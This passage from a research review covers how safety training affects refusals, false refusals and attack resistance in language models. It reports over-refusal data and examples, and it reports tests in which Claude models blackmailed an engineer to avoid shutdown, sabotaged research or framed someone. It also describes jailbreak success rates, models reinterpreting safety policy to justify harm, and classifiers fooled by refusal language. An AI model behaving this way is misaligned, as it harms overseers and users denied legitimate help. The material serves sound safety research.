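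Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from an earlier collection of conversations to train the model to represent the two groups differently at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. The researchers prove, under assumptions that include the frozen layers, that separating the representations lowers an upper bound on $K$. The model is then trained with ordinary SFT on general instructions and 1,000 refusals.

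The table shows how often the models answered harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which was not part of the training data, and how often they responded safely to harmful prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless answered | Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses | Llama-3-8B, harmless answered | Llama-3-8B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34% | 95% | 59% | 93% |
| SFT with XSTest's harmless prompts added | 53% | 95% | 59% | 91% |
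| Contrastive refinement, then SFT | 71% | 94% | 85% | 91% |

The second row serves as a control, using the same harmless prompts in ordinary SFT. Contrastive refinement did better on both models, which suggests that comparing the two groups helped. On the other tests outside the training data, the gains over plain SFT were smaller, between 3 and 11 points for these two models. Llama also lost some general knowledge, and its score on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

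The two groups of prompts came from different sources and were not matched, so the model could have separated them partly by style. However, style alone is unlikely to explain the gains on several other test sets. Using matched pairs at this stage would make it harder for the model to rely on style, but the researchers did not try it.

In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs for models that read images as well as text. Their dataset contains 10,115 pairs with identical text, where the image determines whether the request is safe. One question, about configuring attachments to "shoot a group of people from a long distance", would be harmless with a picture of a camera but alarming with a picture of a rifle.

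For each pair, they take a response $y$ that suits the image $m$ and the question $q$, then compare its probability with the same response's probability after the other image, $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m', q)}\right).$$

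The fractions have the same meaning as in DPO, but this loss keeps the response fixed and compares two inputs. If $y$ is a refusal, the loss makes it more likely after the dangerous image relative to the harmless one. A text-only version could compare how likely the red teamer's refusal is after the request for a threat and after the frightened user's request. Like DPO, the loss could make a good response less likely. Wu and colleagues combined it with DPO and a small SFT term.

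An image-editing model made some dangerous images harmless and some harmless images dangerous. Both groups therefore included edited images, so that signs of editing would not reveal the answer.

Wu and colleagues trained three models on this dataset and compared it with four other datasets. All three models had their highest average safety scores with this dataset, but only by 0.8 to 1.4 points over the next best. After training on the full dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe responses to 96.9% of harmful requests and refused 6.3% of harmless ones. They report a better balance between safety and false refusals than with the other datasets, but they used the extra loss only with their own dataset.

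In their most informative control, the researchers kept the extra loss but replaced the second image in each pair with a random crop of the first. The two images still differed, but the difference was no longer designed to change the right response. This gave a worse balance between safety and false refusals, which supports the idea that a pair has to isolate the relevant difference, at least for images. One weakness is that the model that scored safety in the tests had also helped label the training data.

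### Who wrote the prompts and responses

People wrote the matched texts in the classification experiments, but those experiments had labels instead of responses. In the refusal experiments, language models wrote most of the prompts and nearly all of the known responses.

| Study | Authors of the contrasting inputs | Authors of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Online reviewers and crowdworkers | None, only labels |
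| Sen and colleagues | Social media users, crowdworkers and expert annotators | None, only labels |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4 and other language models | Language models |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | An automated generator | Mainly the model in training |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | Researchers and crowdworkers, in two unmatched sets | GPT-4o, for the refusals |
| Wu and colleagues | Language and image models, guided by human red-team examples | Nine vision-language models |

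None of these studies combined matched prompts with human-written responses. A direct test would train two groups of models on the same harmful prompts, with the same refusals written by red teamers. One group would also train on a harmless match for each harmful prompt, with a helpful human-written answer. The control group would instead train on the same number of harmless prompts about the same subjects, also with human-written answers, but not matched to individual harmful prompts. If the first group did better on new prompts from a different source, the difference would be due to the matching.

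## Experiments that add stated reasons to the response

With a matched pair of prompts, the model must infer why one request is acceptable and the other is not. A written alternative response can state the reason, but the model may not use it to decide what to refuse. The most detailed evidence on whether it does comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but that evidence is about how a model acts when it works on its own.

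### Anthropic's training on ethical reasoning

Earlier research at Anthropic put AI models into fictional dilemmas and found that some, including Claude 4 models, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22% of the time across three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

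The first experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 conversations that resembled the tests. Each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. Another model checked that the assistant never took the unethical option in these conversations, but training on them reduced the rate of unethical behavior in the tests only to 15%.

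The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios, with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, and work openly within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, leaving only the scenario and the response. The assistant still declined the unethical option but explained its ethical reasons at greater length. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

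In a third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma, and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on defensive measures that software can take without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why the decision needs the operations teams and executives, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. This answer is closer to a good alternative response than those in the test-like scenarios, because it declines part of a request, gives a reason and offers help.

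| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset did as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and it gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of the model's behavior. Training on scenarios like the tests can hide misbehavior that remains in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

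### How the advice was written

Anthropic has published a document, called a constitution, that describes how Claude should think and behave. The researchers used it to generate the advice dataset in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
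4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it to be more realistic.
5. Generate a response under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the whole conversation to Claude with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to follow that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out the fourth step raised the rate of harmful choices to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19%, hardly better than no extra training. The unrevised responses probably contained ethical reasoning too, because the model that wrote them was also following an instruction about the constitution, but they had not been reviewed against the relevant principle.

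A developer could use the same step with human writers. One red teamer would write the alternative response, and a second would revise it with the relevant part of the policy open. No one has tested whether that would produce a similar gain.

### What the comparison leaves open

The drop from 15% to 3% is an imperfect measure of the value of reasons because the two datasets differed in other ways. The 15% dataset also contained some ethical reasoning, so the comparison is between a little and a lot. In an excerpt that Kutasov and colleagues print from that dataset, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity". The added instruction may also have made the responses clearer, more careful or longer.

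To check whether the amount of data explained the result, the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 conversations and repeated some of the measurements. The results were similar. This controls for the number of examples but not for their length or quality.

Another of their results suggests that something besides reasons also mattered. They placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training, and this lowered the rate of harmful choices further. The instruction changed the context of the responses without adding reasons to them.

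As with the added instruction, the experiment does not show why the final rewrite helped. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the writing. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

These results may not carry over to red teamers' alternatives. Models wrote all the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's reasons would work as well. The main tests also measured the assistant's own conduct, such as whether it would blackmail someone. A model could learn to behave well on such tests without getting better at telling a request for a threat from a request for a spooky party message.

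### Different reasons for the same behavior

One way to rule out length and quality is to keep the examples of behavior identical and change only the reason the model has read for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the preferences. One set explained them by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other by a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

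The two models then generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning conversations. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and conversations together.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that the content of a stated reason can shape what a model learns from examples. The cheese conversations fit more than one rule, as do response pairs that fit both the word rule and the intimidation rule, and the documents helped determine which rule the model learned from the conversations. But the reasons came in separate documents, before the examples, and in far more text than a red teamer would write. The experiment doesn't show that a sentence inside each response would have the same effect.

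A second experiment compared reasons with additional rules. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a policy with the same five rules for an AI agent. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules, making it as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents about each version and then on conversations that followed it, using the same number of tokens each time.

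Models behaved better with either explanations or subrules than with the bare rules alone, so part of the benefit came from having more detail of any kind. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, its rate fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

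### A less encouraging result and a partial replication

Training on documents that give reasons doesn't always change behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action, another on the same number about systems that chose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. The documents explained why the AI had avoided the other option. All three copies then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

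The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions close to their subject. But on most tests of conversation, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen no such documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by drawing attention to AI misbehavior, whichever side they showed.

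The same explanation could apply to reasons in refusals. A reason that mentions fear and threats may help partly because it brings up the subject of harm, even if the model does not learn how the threat causes harm. Testing this requires a control like OpenAI's, with text on the same subject but with a different message. OpenAI's results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the experiments differed. OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a policy and deliberately left out safety training, while Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the desired behavior.

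Later in 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods to train Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of desirable traits, had a stronger model write and revise responses that displayed them, and trained on the results. SFT on these responses improved the model on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data in form and subject. One test checked whether the model, acting as a therapist, would endorse a client's delusions. Adding documents about the traits helped on most tests.

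They also found that their early models could list the traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

To teach appropriate caution, the Google DeepMind team wrote responses in which the assistant asked for clarification when a question was vague. Each example seemed harmless on its own, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Their explanation is that if nearly every training example calls for some behavior, the model can learn to always produce it. False refusals could plausibly arise the same way, since including a good reason in each refusal does not show the model when no refusal is needed.

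### Replies based on rules of thumb

An older experiment comes closer to red teaming because people wrote the replies. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains about 58,000 conversations in which one speaker says something harmful or unethical and the other tries to change their mind. GPT-3 drafted the first speaker's lines. Crowdworkers then chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb, such as "You should look out for others", and wrote a reply based on them. The candidate rules came from earlier datasets and models.

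The researchers trained two versions of a chatbot called Prost on a mix of these conversations and ordinary ones. One version learned to write only the crowdworker's reply, while the other learned to write the rule of thumb and then the reply. Both trained on the same human-written replies.

Crowdworkers compared the two versions on 400 test conversations and could rate them as tied. The researchers also used classifiers to rate both versions' replies to offensive comments from Reddit.

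| Measure | Reply only | Rule, then reply |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (48.3% ties) | 21.9% | 29.6% |
| More prosocial (69.8% ties) | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| More respectful (79.3% ties) | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| Disagreed with offensive comments | 14.8% | 38.7% |
| Agreed with offensive comments | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Flagged as offensive | 6.0% | 19.3% |

Adding the rule produced small gains in the direct comparison and a large increase in disagreement with offensive comments. The higher rate of flagged replies may be partly a measurement error. A model often repeats a slur when rejecting it, as in "It's not right to think gays are animals", and a classifier may react to the words and miss the negation. A red teamer who names the harm in each refusal could cause the same error if the developer checks the results with such a classifier.

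The comparison probably understates the value of having a reason, because the workers wrote with the rule in mind and many of their replies may already express it. It also combines two effects, since the second version both trained on the rules and wrote a rule before each reply in the tests, which gave it extra text to build on. Giving a model the right rule clearly helps, though training it to find that rule by itself is harder. When the researchers gave the second version the rule that a worker had chosen, its replies became more like the human ones. In a separate test, they put generated rules into GPT-3's prompt, and judges preferred the results by a wide margin.

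### Adding a reason to a refusal

Kim and Kim tested the effect of giving reasons in refusals of harmful requests, the setting closest to red teamers' alternatives. Their earlier comparison showed that removing the stock statement from a refusal reduced false refusals. They also trained models on the statement alone, so their results show the effect of adding a reason to a bare refusal. The table shows how often two models answered the safe prompts in XSTest, and how often they complied with harmful prompts on average across four benchmarks that include disguised attacks.

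| Refusals in training | Llama-3.1-8B, safe prompts answered | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts answered | Mistral-7B, safe prompts answered | Mistral-7B, harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 25% | 56% | 27% |
| Statement and reason | 39% | 21% | 49% | 16% |
| Reason only | 71% | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Adding a reason after the statement made both models more resistant to harmful prompts, but also made them refuse more safe ones. The models improved on both measures only when the reason replaced the statement.

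The repeated opening seems largely responsible for the refusals of safe prompts. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered 44% of the safe prompts, compared with 71% without the phrase. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but in training it appeared only on replies to harmful prompts. When the responses combined a refusal statement with a reason, using 15 differently worded statements instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55%. Human writers might vary their openings without being told to, unless their guidelines give them a standard phrase.

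The comparison between generic and request-specific reasons is the best evidence that the content of the reason matters. The two versions differed by only a few words, so they were similar in length and quality. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts after training on specific reasons and 66% after training on generic ones, while Mistral answered 83% and 69%. Both models also complied with slightly more harmful requests after training on specific reasons, and Mistral's compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 8%.

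Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reason. A specific reason repeats or paraphrases words from the prompt, which may help the model link the refusal to the requested act without learning why the act is harmful. A control could name the act without giving a reason, as in "You have asked about counterfeiting money, which I can't help with".

### Reasoning about a written policy

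Reasoning models can also give reasons before the answer, in a written chain of thought. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) trained such models to consult a safety policy as they reason. OpenAI gave a model a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, and had it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy text and used the prompts, reasoning and answers for SFT, so the model had to learn to recall the policy by itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model that could see the policy.

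In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in an encoded message for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornography site, so that the police cannot find him. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the law, and refuses in one sentence without giving a reason. The method therefore separates using a reason to help the model decide from using it to explain the decision to the user, whereas the reason in a red teamer's alternative response does both.

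OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained this way, resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. The two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not show how much the policy reasoning contributed. People wrote the policy, but not the answers or reasoning in the training data.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built an open dataset on the same principle and tested the reasoning separately. They wrote policies for eight categories of harm, sorted about 41,000 harmful requests into them, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reason about the relevant policy before answering. GPT-4o scored each result for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. From the 2,368 examples with perfect scores, the researchers picked 1,000 that covered a wide range of harms and sources.

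They then trained models with and without the reasoning. The answers were identical in both cases. The table shows the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Reasoning and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning model, 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning model, 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
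| Ordinary model, 1.5 billion | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary model, 7 billion | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary model, 8 billion | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning helped every reasoning model, especially the smallest, but made every ordinary model slightly less safe. This fits a simpler explanation, that models learn best from text in the form they already produce. If the reasons worked mainly by explaining why requests are harmful, both types of model should have benefited. Removing the reasoning also forces a reasoning model to answer in an unfamiliar form. An ordinary chat model may therefore learn better from a short reason within the reply than from a long passage before it.

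The quality of the reasoning had a separate effect. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was safe 83.9% of the time when trained on a version of the dataset with the same number of lower-scoring examples, compared with 93.3% for the original version. Good reasoning didn't prevent false refusals. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered an average of 68.9% of the borderline harmless prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests raised this to 78.1% but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

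### Short and templated reasons

If the content of the reasoning is what helps, cutting it down or turning it into a checklist should reduce the benefit. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on four reasoning models. They trained each on 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts and 100 answers to harmless ones, and varied the reasoning before the refusals:

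- Unguided: DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in its usual way.
- Guided: DeepSeek-R1 followed instructions to look for risks and refuse at once if it found any.
- Short: GPT-4o reasoned briefly about whether the request was harmful.
- Template: GPT-4o went through eight categories of harm and marked whether each applied.
- None: every harmful prompt received the same one-sentence refusal.

The table shows the average success rate of three kinds of attack, each based on the same 50 harmful questions.

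| Reasoning in training | Average length in tokens | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Unguided | 566 | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Guided | 397 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short | 155 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Template | 176 | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| None | 17 | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

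The longest reasoning was among the least effective, so length alone can't explain the benefit of stated reasons. The checklist did as well as free-form reasoning, which suggests that a detailed argument isn't necessary either. It may be enough for the model to stop and classify the request. But the checklist still named a specific kind of harm for each request, so although this result shows that formulaic reasons can work, it doesn't show that irrelevant ones would.

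The last row is harder to interpret. Three of the models resisted attacks much less well without reasoning, but Qwen3-14B had its best result. However, its score on a coding benchmark fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Unlike the others, these examples all used a single fixed refusal, which Kim and Kim found to be harmful in itself. A fairer control would have used varied refusals without reasons.

The study does not establish how the different kinds of reasoning affect false refusals. No kind consistently produced the lowest rate across models, and the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from XSTest.

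Zhang and colleagues also found that some kinds of faulty reasoning in the training data can make a model easier to attack. In many of the unguided examples, the model decided against the harmful part of a request but considered going along with its framing, such as playing a character the user had invented. They call this weak vacillation. Removing other kinds of faulty reasoning did not lower the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%, with 250 examples in each case. None of these examples contained a harmful answer. A red teamer who spends half of an alternative response sympathizing with the user's story before refusing might introduce a similar weakness.

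### Whether the model acts on its stated reason

A model can state a good reason to refuse and then comply anyway. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a trained model concludes that it should decline to write a sensational news story that uses harmful stereotypes, tells the user it cannot help, and then writes the story. In another, it reasons that it must refuse to plan a theft, apologizes, and continues with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide".

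These failures show only that the link between reason and behavior is imperfect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that holding the chain of thought fixed makes it much more predictable whether the model will refuse, so the reasoning does influence the outcome. That evidence applies to reasons that come before the decision. A typical alternative response puts the refusal first, so the reason comes too late to influence it. The reason can help only through what the model learns in training, or if the writer puts it before the refusal.

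### Separating the reason from length and quality

None of these experiments included reasons that were well written but irrelevant. A developer with a collection of human-written alternatives could easily create this control by swapping the reasons between prompts. For example, a request for counterfeit money would be paired with the explanation of why a threat is wrong. The training data would contain the same sentences, and only the match between reason and request would be lost. If models trained on the original and the swapped reasons generalized equally well, the content of the reasons would not be what helped. If the original version did better, part of the difference might still come from mismatched text confusing the model, so the developer would also need a version with generic reasons of equal length.

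Li and colleagues' cheese experiment suggests a design that avoids mismatched text. Two groups of models would train on the same prompts and refusals, but with different reasons, both of which fit the refusal. For the ex-partner prompt, one reason could be that a threat would make the ex fear for their safety, and the other that the assistant doesn't get involved in contact between former partners. Reviewers unaware of the study's purpose could check that the two sets of reasons were equally long and well written.

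The reasons lead to different predictions for new requests. The first implies that the model should refuse to write a threat to a neighbor but agree to write a polite text asking an ex to return some books. The second implies that the model should refuse the polite text, and it gives no grounds for refusing the threat. Both groups would probably refuse the threat anyway, because models learn from earlier training that threats are wrong, so the polite text would be the more revealing test. If the second group refused it more often, the difference would have to come from the content of the reasons.

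Researchers could divide the gain from Anthropic's final rewrite in a similar way. One group of editors would improve the wording of each response without adding or changing any reasons, and another would correct and complete the reasons without changing the rest of the response. The training data in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) gives reasons for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, explaining why each harmless request is safe to answer. It would be worth doing the same here, so that a model could not treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that it should refuse.

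## What tests of trained models show about surface cues

Researchers can also test finished models for reliance on surface cues, whatever data the models were trained on. These tests show whether a model reacts to particular words and how often that leads to mistakes. Tracing a mistake to one part of the training data is much harder, because developers seldom publish that data and models learn from many kinds of text.

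### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The 250 safe prompts in XSTest are of ten types, each resembling unsafe prompts in a different way. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about violence in video games, historical events, or the private details of fictional characters.

In 2023, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of these prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with an explicitly safe context. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it mentioned the harmless context but still refused, saying it could not explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life".

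Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting. They suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, also contributed to the refusals. Without it, the same model fully refused only 14% of the safe prompts.

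By August 2026, leading models almost never failed this test. Jordan (2026) studied persuasion in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, but first sent six commercial models thousands of prompts from public tests. The table shows how often two judge models agreed that a model had refused a harmless prompt. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer tests with harder prompts.

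| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

On XSTest, a rate of 0.4% corresponds to a single prompt. The prompts have been public since 2023, and several of the experiments described earlier used them in training, so the low rates may partly reflect training on prompts of this kind.

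The higher rates are also hard to interpret because the newer prompts are less obviously harmless. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reprints a FalseReject prompt about where to place small tracking devices to monitor someone's movements through an apartment complex, for a documentary about privacy. A model could decline this because of the risk of stalking, without reacting to any single word.

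Anthropic's separate input filter blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, almost three times as many as the model itself refused. Jordan counted the blocked prompts separately, and the table leaves them out.

Surface cues can also mislead testers when they count refusals. Testers commonly look for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". Röttger and colleagues found that this method misclassified GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began with condolences. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including harmful ones, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%. The model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%.

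### Passing one test and failing another

Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses in a model but can't establish that it is strong in general. Li and colleagues' results illustrate this. They trained two models that had no prior safety training on several datasets, using the same settings. Their own dataset, LIS, has 2,400 examples, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless prompts that look risky. WildJailbreak also contains both kinds, while TRIDENT-Edge has only harmful prompts. The table shows false refusal rates.

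| Training data | Llama 3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama 3.1-8B, FalseReject | Qwen3.5-9B, XSTest | Qwen3.5-9B, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 examples | 34.8% | 10.5% | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 6.4% | 48.7% | 6.0% | 56.3% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 | 59.2% | 36.7% | 41.2% | 33.8% |

WildJailbreak produced the lowest refusal rate on XSTest and the highest on FalseReject, in both models. LIS did far better on FalseReject, probably because its method of writing harmless prompts was modeled on FalseReject's. The models seem to have learned from each dataset to accept a particular style of harmless prompt. Learning what makes a request harmless should have improved their results on both tests. A developer who used only one of these tests could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a set of alternative responses.

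### Changing one word

A more direct test for surface cues is to change a word while keeping the request the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

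This is good evidence that wording can cause a false refusal, since the request stayed the same. The effect was far from total, so a single word was seldom the only cause.

The researchers then added alarming words, such as slurs and terms for violent crimes, to the end of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than when they added neutral words. These refusals don't clearly show a reaction to vocabulary alone, because in 98.6% of them the model treated the added word as part of the request. A person who received a harmless question with a slur at the end might also wonder what the sender wanted. The synonym test avoids this problem.

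The words with the strongest effects differed between models. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by their effect inside each of eight models. The rankings for the other seven models correlated with the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B at between 0.36 and 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. A red teamer writing harmless prompts that contain a model's trigger words would therefore need to test that model first.

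Jordan's results suggest that the kind of response a user asks for can affect whether a model refuses more than the topic does. Jordan examined 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered a harmless or controversial prompt. Each prompt asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan had the prompts rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the model answered on every attempt in 263 cases. About 29 such cases would be expected if rewriting had made no difference.

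A rule that only banned certain topics could not produce this result. However, the rewriting changed both the wording and the kind of answer requested. Jordan acknowledges that the experiment had no control in which the wording changed but the user still asked for the same usable content.

Reliance on alarming words can also lead models to comply with harmful requests that lack them. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that models' refusals of harmful requests depend heavily on overtly alarming language.

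### Phrases that spread from the training text

Older models often refused in set phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical. Two Llama 3.1 models also had their own set phrases, while newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. A set phrase suggests that it appeared repeatedly in the training text, but it doesn't show how the model decides which requests to refuse.

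Li and colleagues report a rare case where the source of a phrase is known. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, wrote the responses to the harmless half of their dataset. Its instructions were to answer the harmless part of each prompt, decline anything directly harmful, and end with a brief summary and an offer of further help. In the finished data, 65.2% of these responses ended with a sentence of the form "I hope this helps".

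The researchers trained a Llama model on the full dataset and tested it on disguised harmful requests. The model ended 20.0% of its safe answers with the stock sentence. Two other models, one trained only on harmful prompts from the same project and the other on TRIDENT-Edge, never used it. The sentence had therefore spread from responses to harmless prompts to responses to harmful ones.

The trained model also copied the structure of Gemini's responses. It typically accepted the legitimate part of a request, pointed out the risky part, declined it and suggested something safer. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned to handle requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

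Some of the published answers look more like a routine. When asked how to "obliterate" a city in a strategy board game, the model gave advice on the game. It then warned that destroying the city could distress players with a personal connection to it, and declined to explain how to destroy a real city, which the user had not asked about. An automated judge counted this as an ordinary answer. In another case, the model put square brackets around the part of the request it was declining, as a template in Gemini's instructions did.

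Developers could use the same idea to trace the influence of human writers. Red teamers could end their alternatives with an unusual but harmless phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data. If the phrase later appeared in false refusals, the developer would know that the wording of those refusals came partly from the alternatives. The model might still have refused those requests without that training, so the developer would need to train a second model without the alternatives to test whether they caused the refusals.

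### A shortcut in the data for safety classifiers

Developers use safety classifiers, which label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, to filter answers, grade experiments and select training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited two datasets used to train such classifiers. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

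The imbalance arises because researchers often get the harmless responses in such datasets from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful responses from models without it.

A classifier can learn a shortcut even if every label in its training data is correct. If a response contains refusal language, the classifier can almost always label it correctly without considering the rest of the text. To learn that the rest matters, it would need examples that decline and then supply the harmful content anyway, as early versions of Llama 2 sometimes did, but these datasets contain almost none. Feng and colleagues found that many safety classifiers can overlook harmful content when the response also contains refusal language.

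Two classifiers trained on another dataset, Aegis2, or on data derived from it, were much less prone to this. The safe responses in Aegis2 are more varied and include direct refusals, explanations of possible harm, and offers of other help. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so this variety may not fully explain the result.

A reward model could learn the same shortcut from red-team records, since the response that declines is usually the better one. A developer could counter this by including records where the refusal is the worse response, such as those where a person has replaced a needlessly evasive answer. Records where the model declined and then complied would also help, because both responses would contain refusal language but only one would be safe.

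The shortcut also matters for interpreting other experiments, because a classifier that relies on it could score a model as safe when the model declines a request and then complies.

### Where in its reasoning a model decides

Behavioral tests show only a model's inputs and outputs, but when a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can also examine when the decision to refuse forms. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes an experiment that cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from there. If all ten versions end the same way, the decision was probably made by that point.

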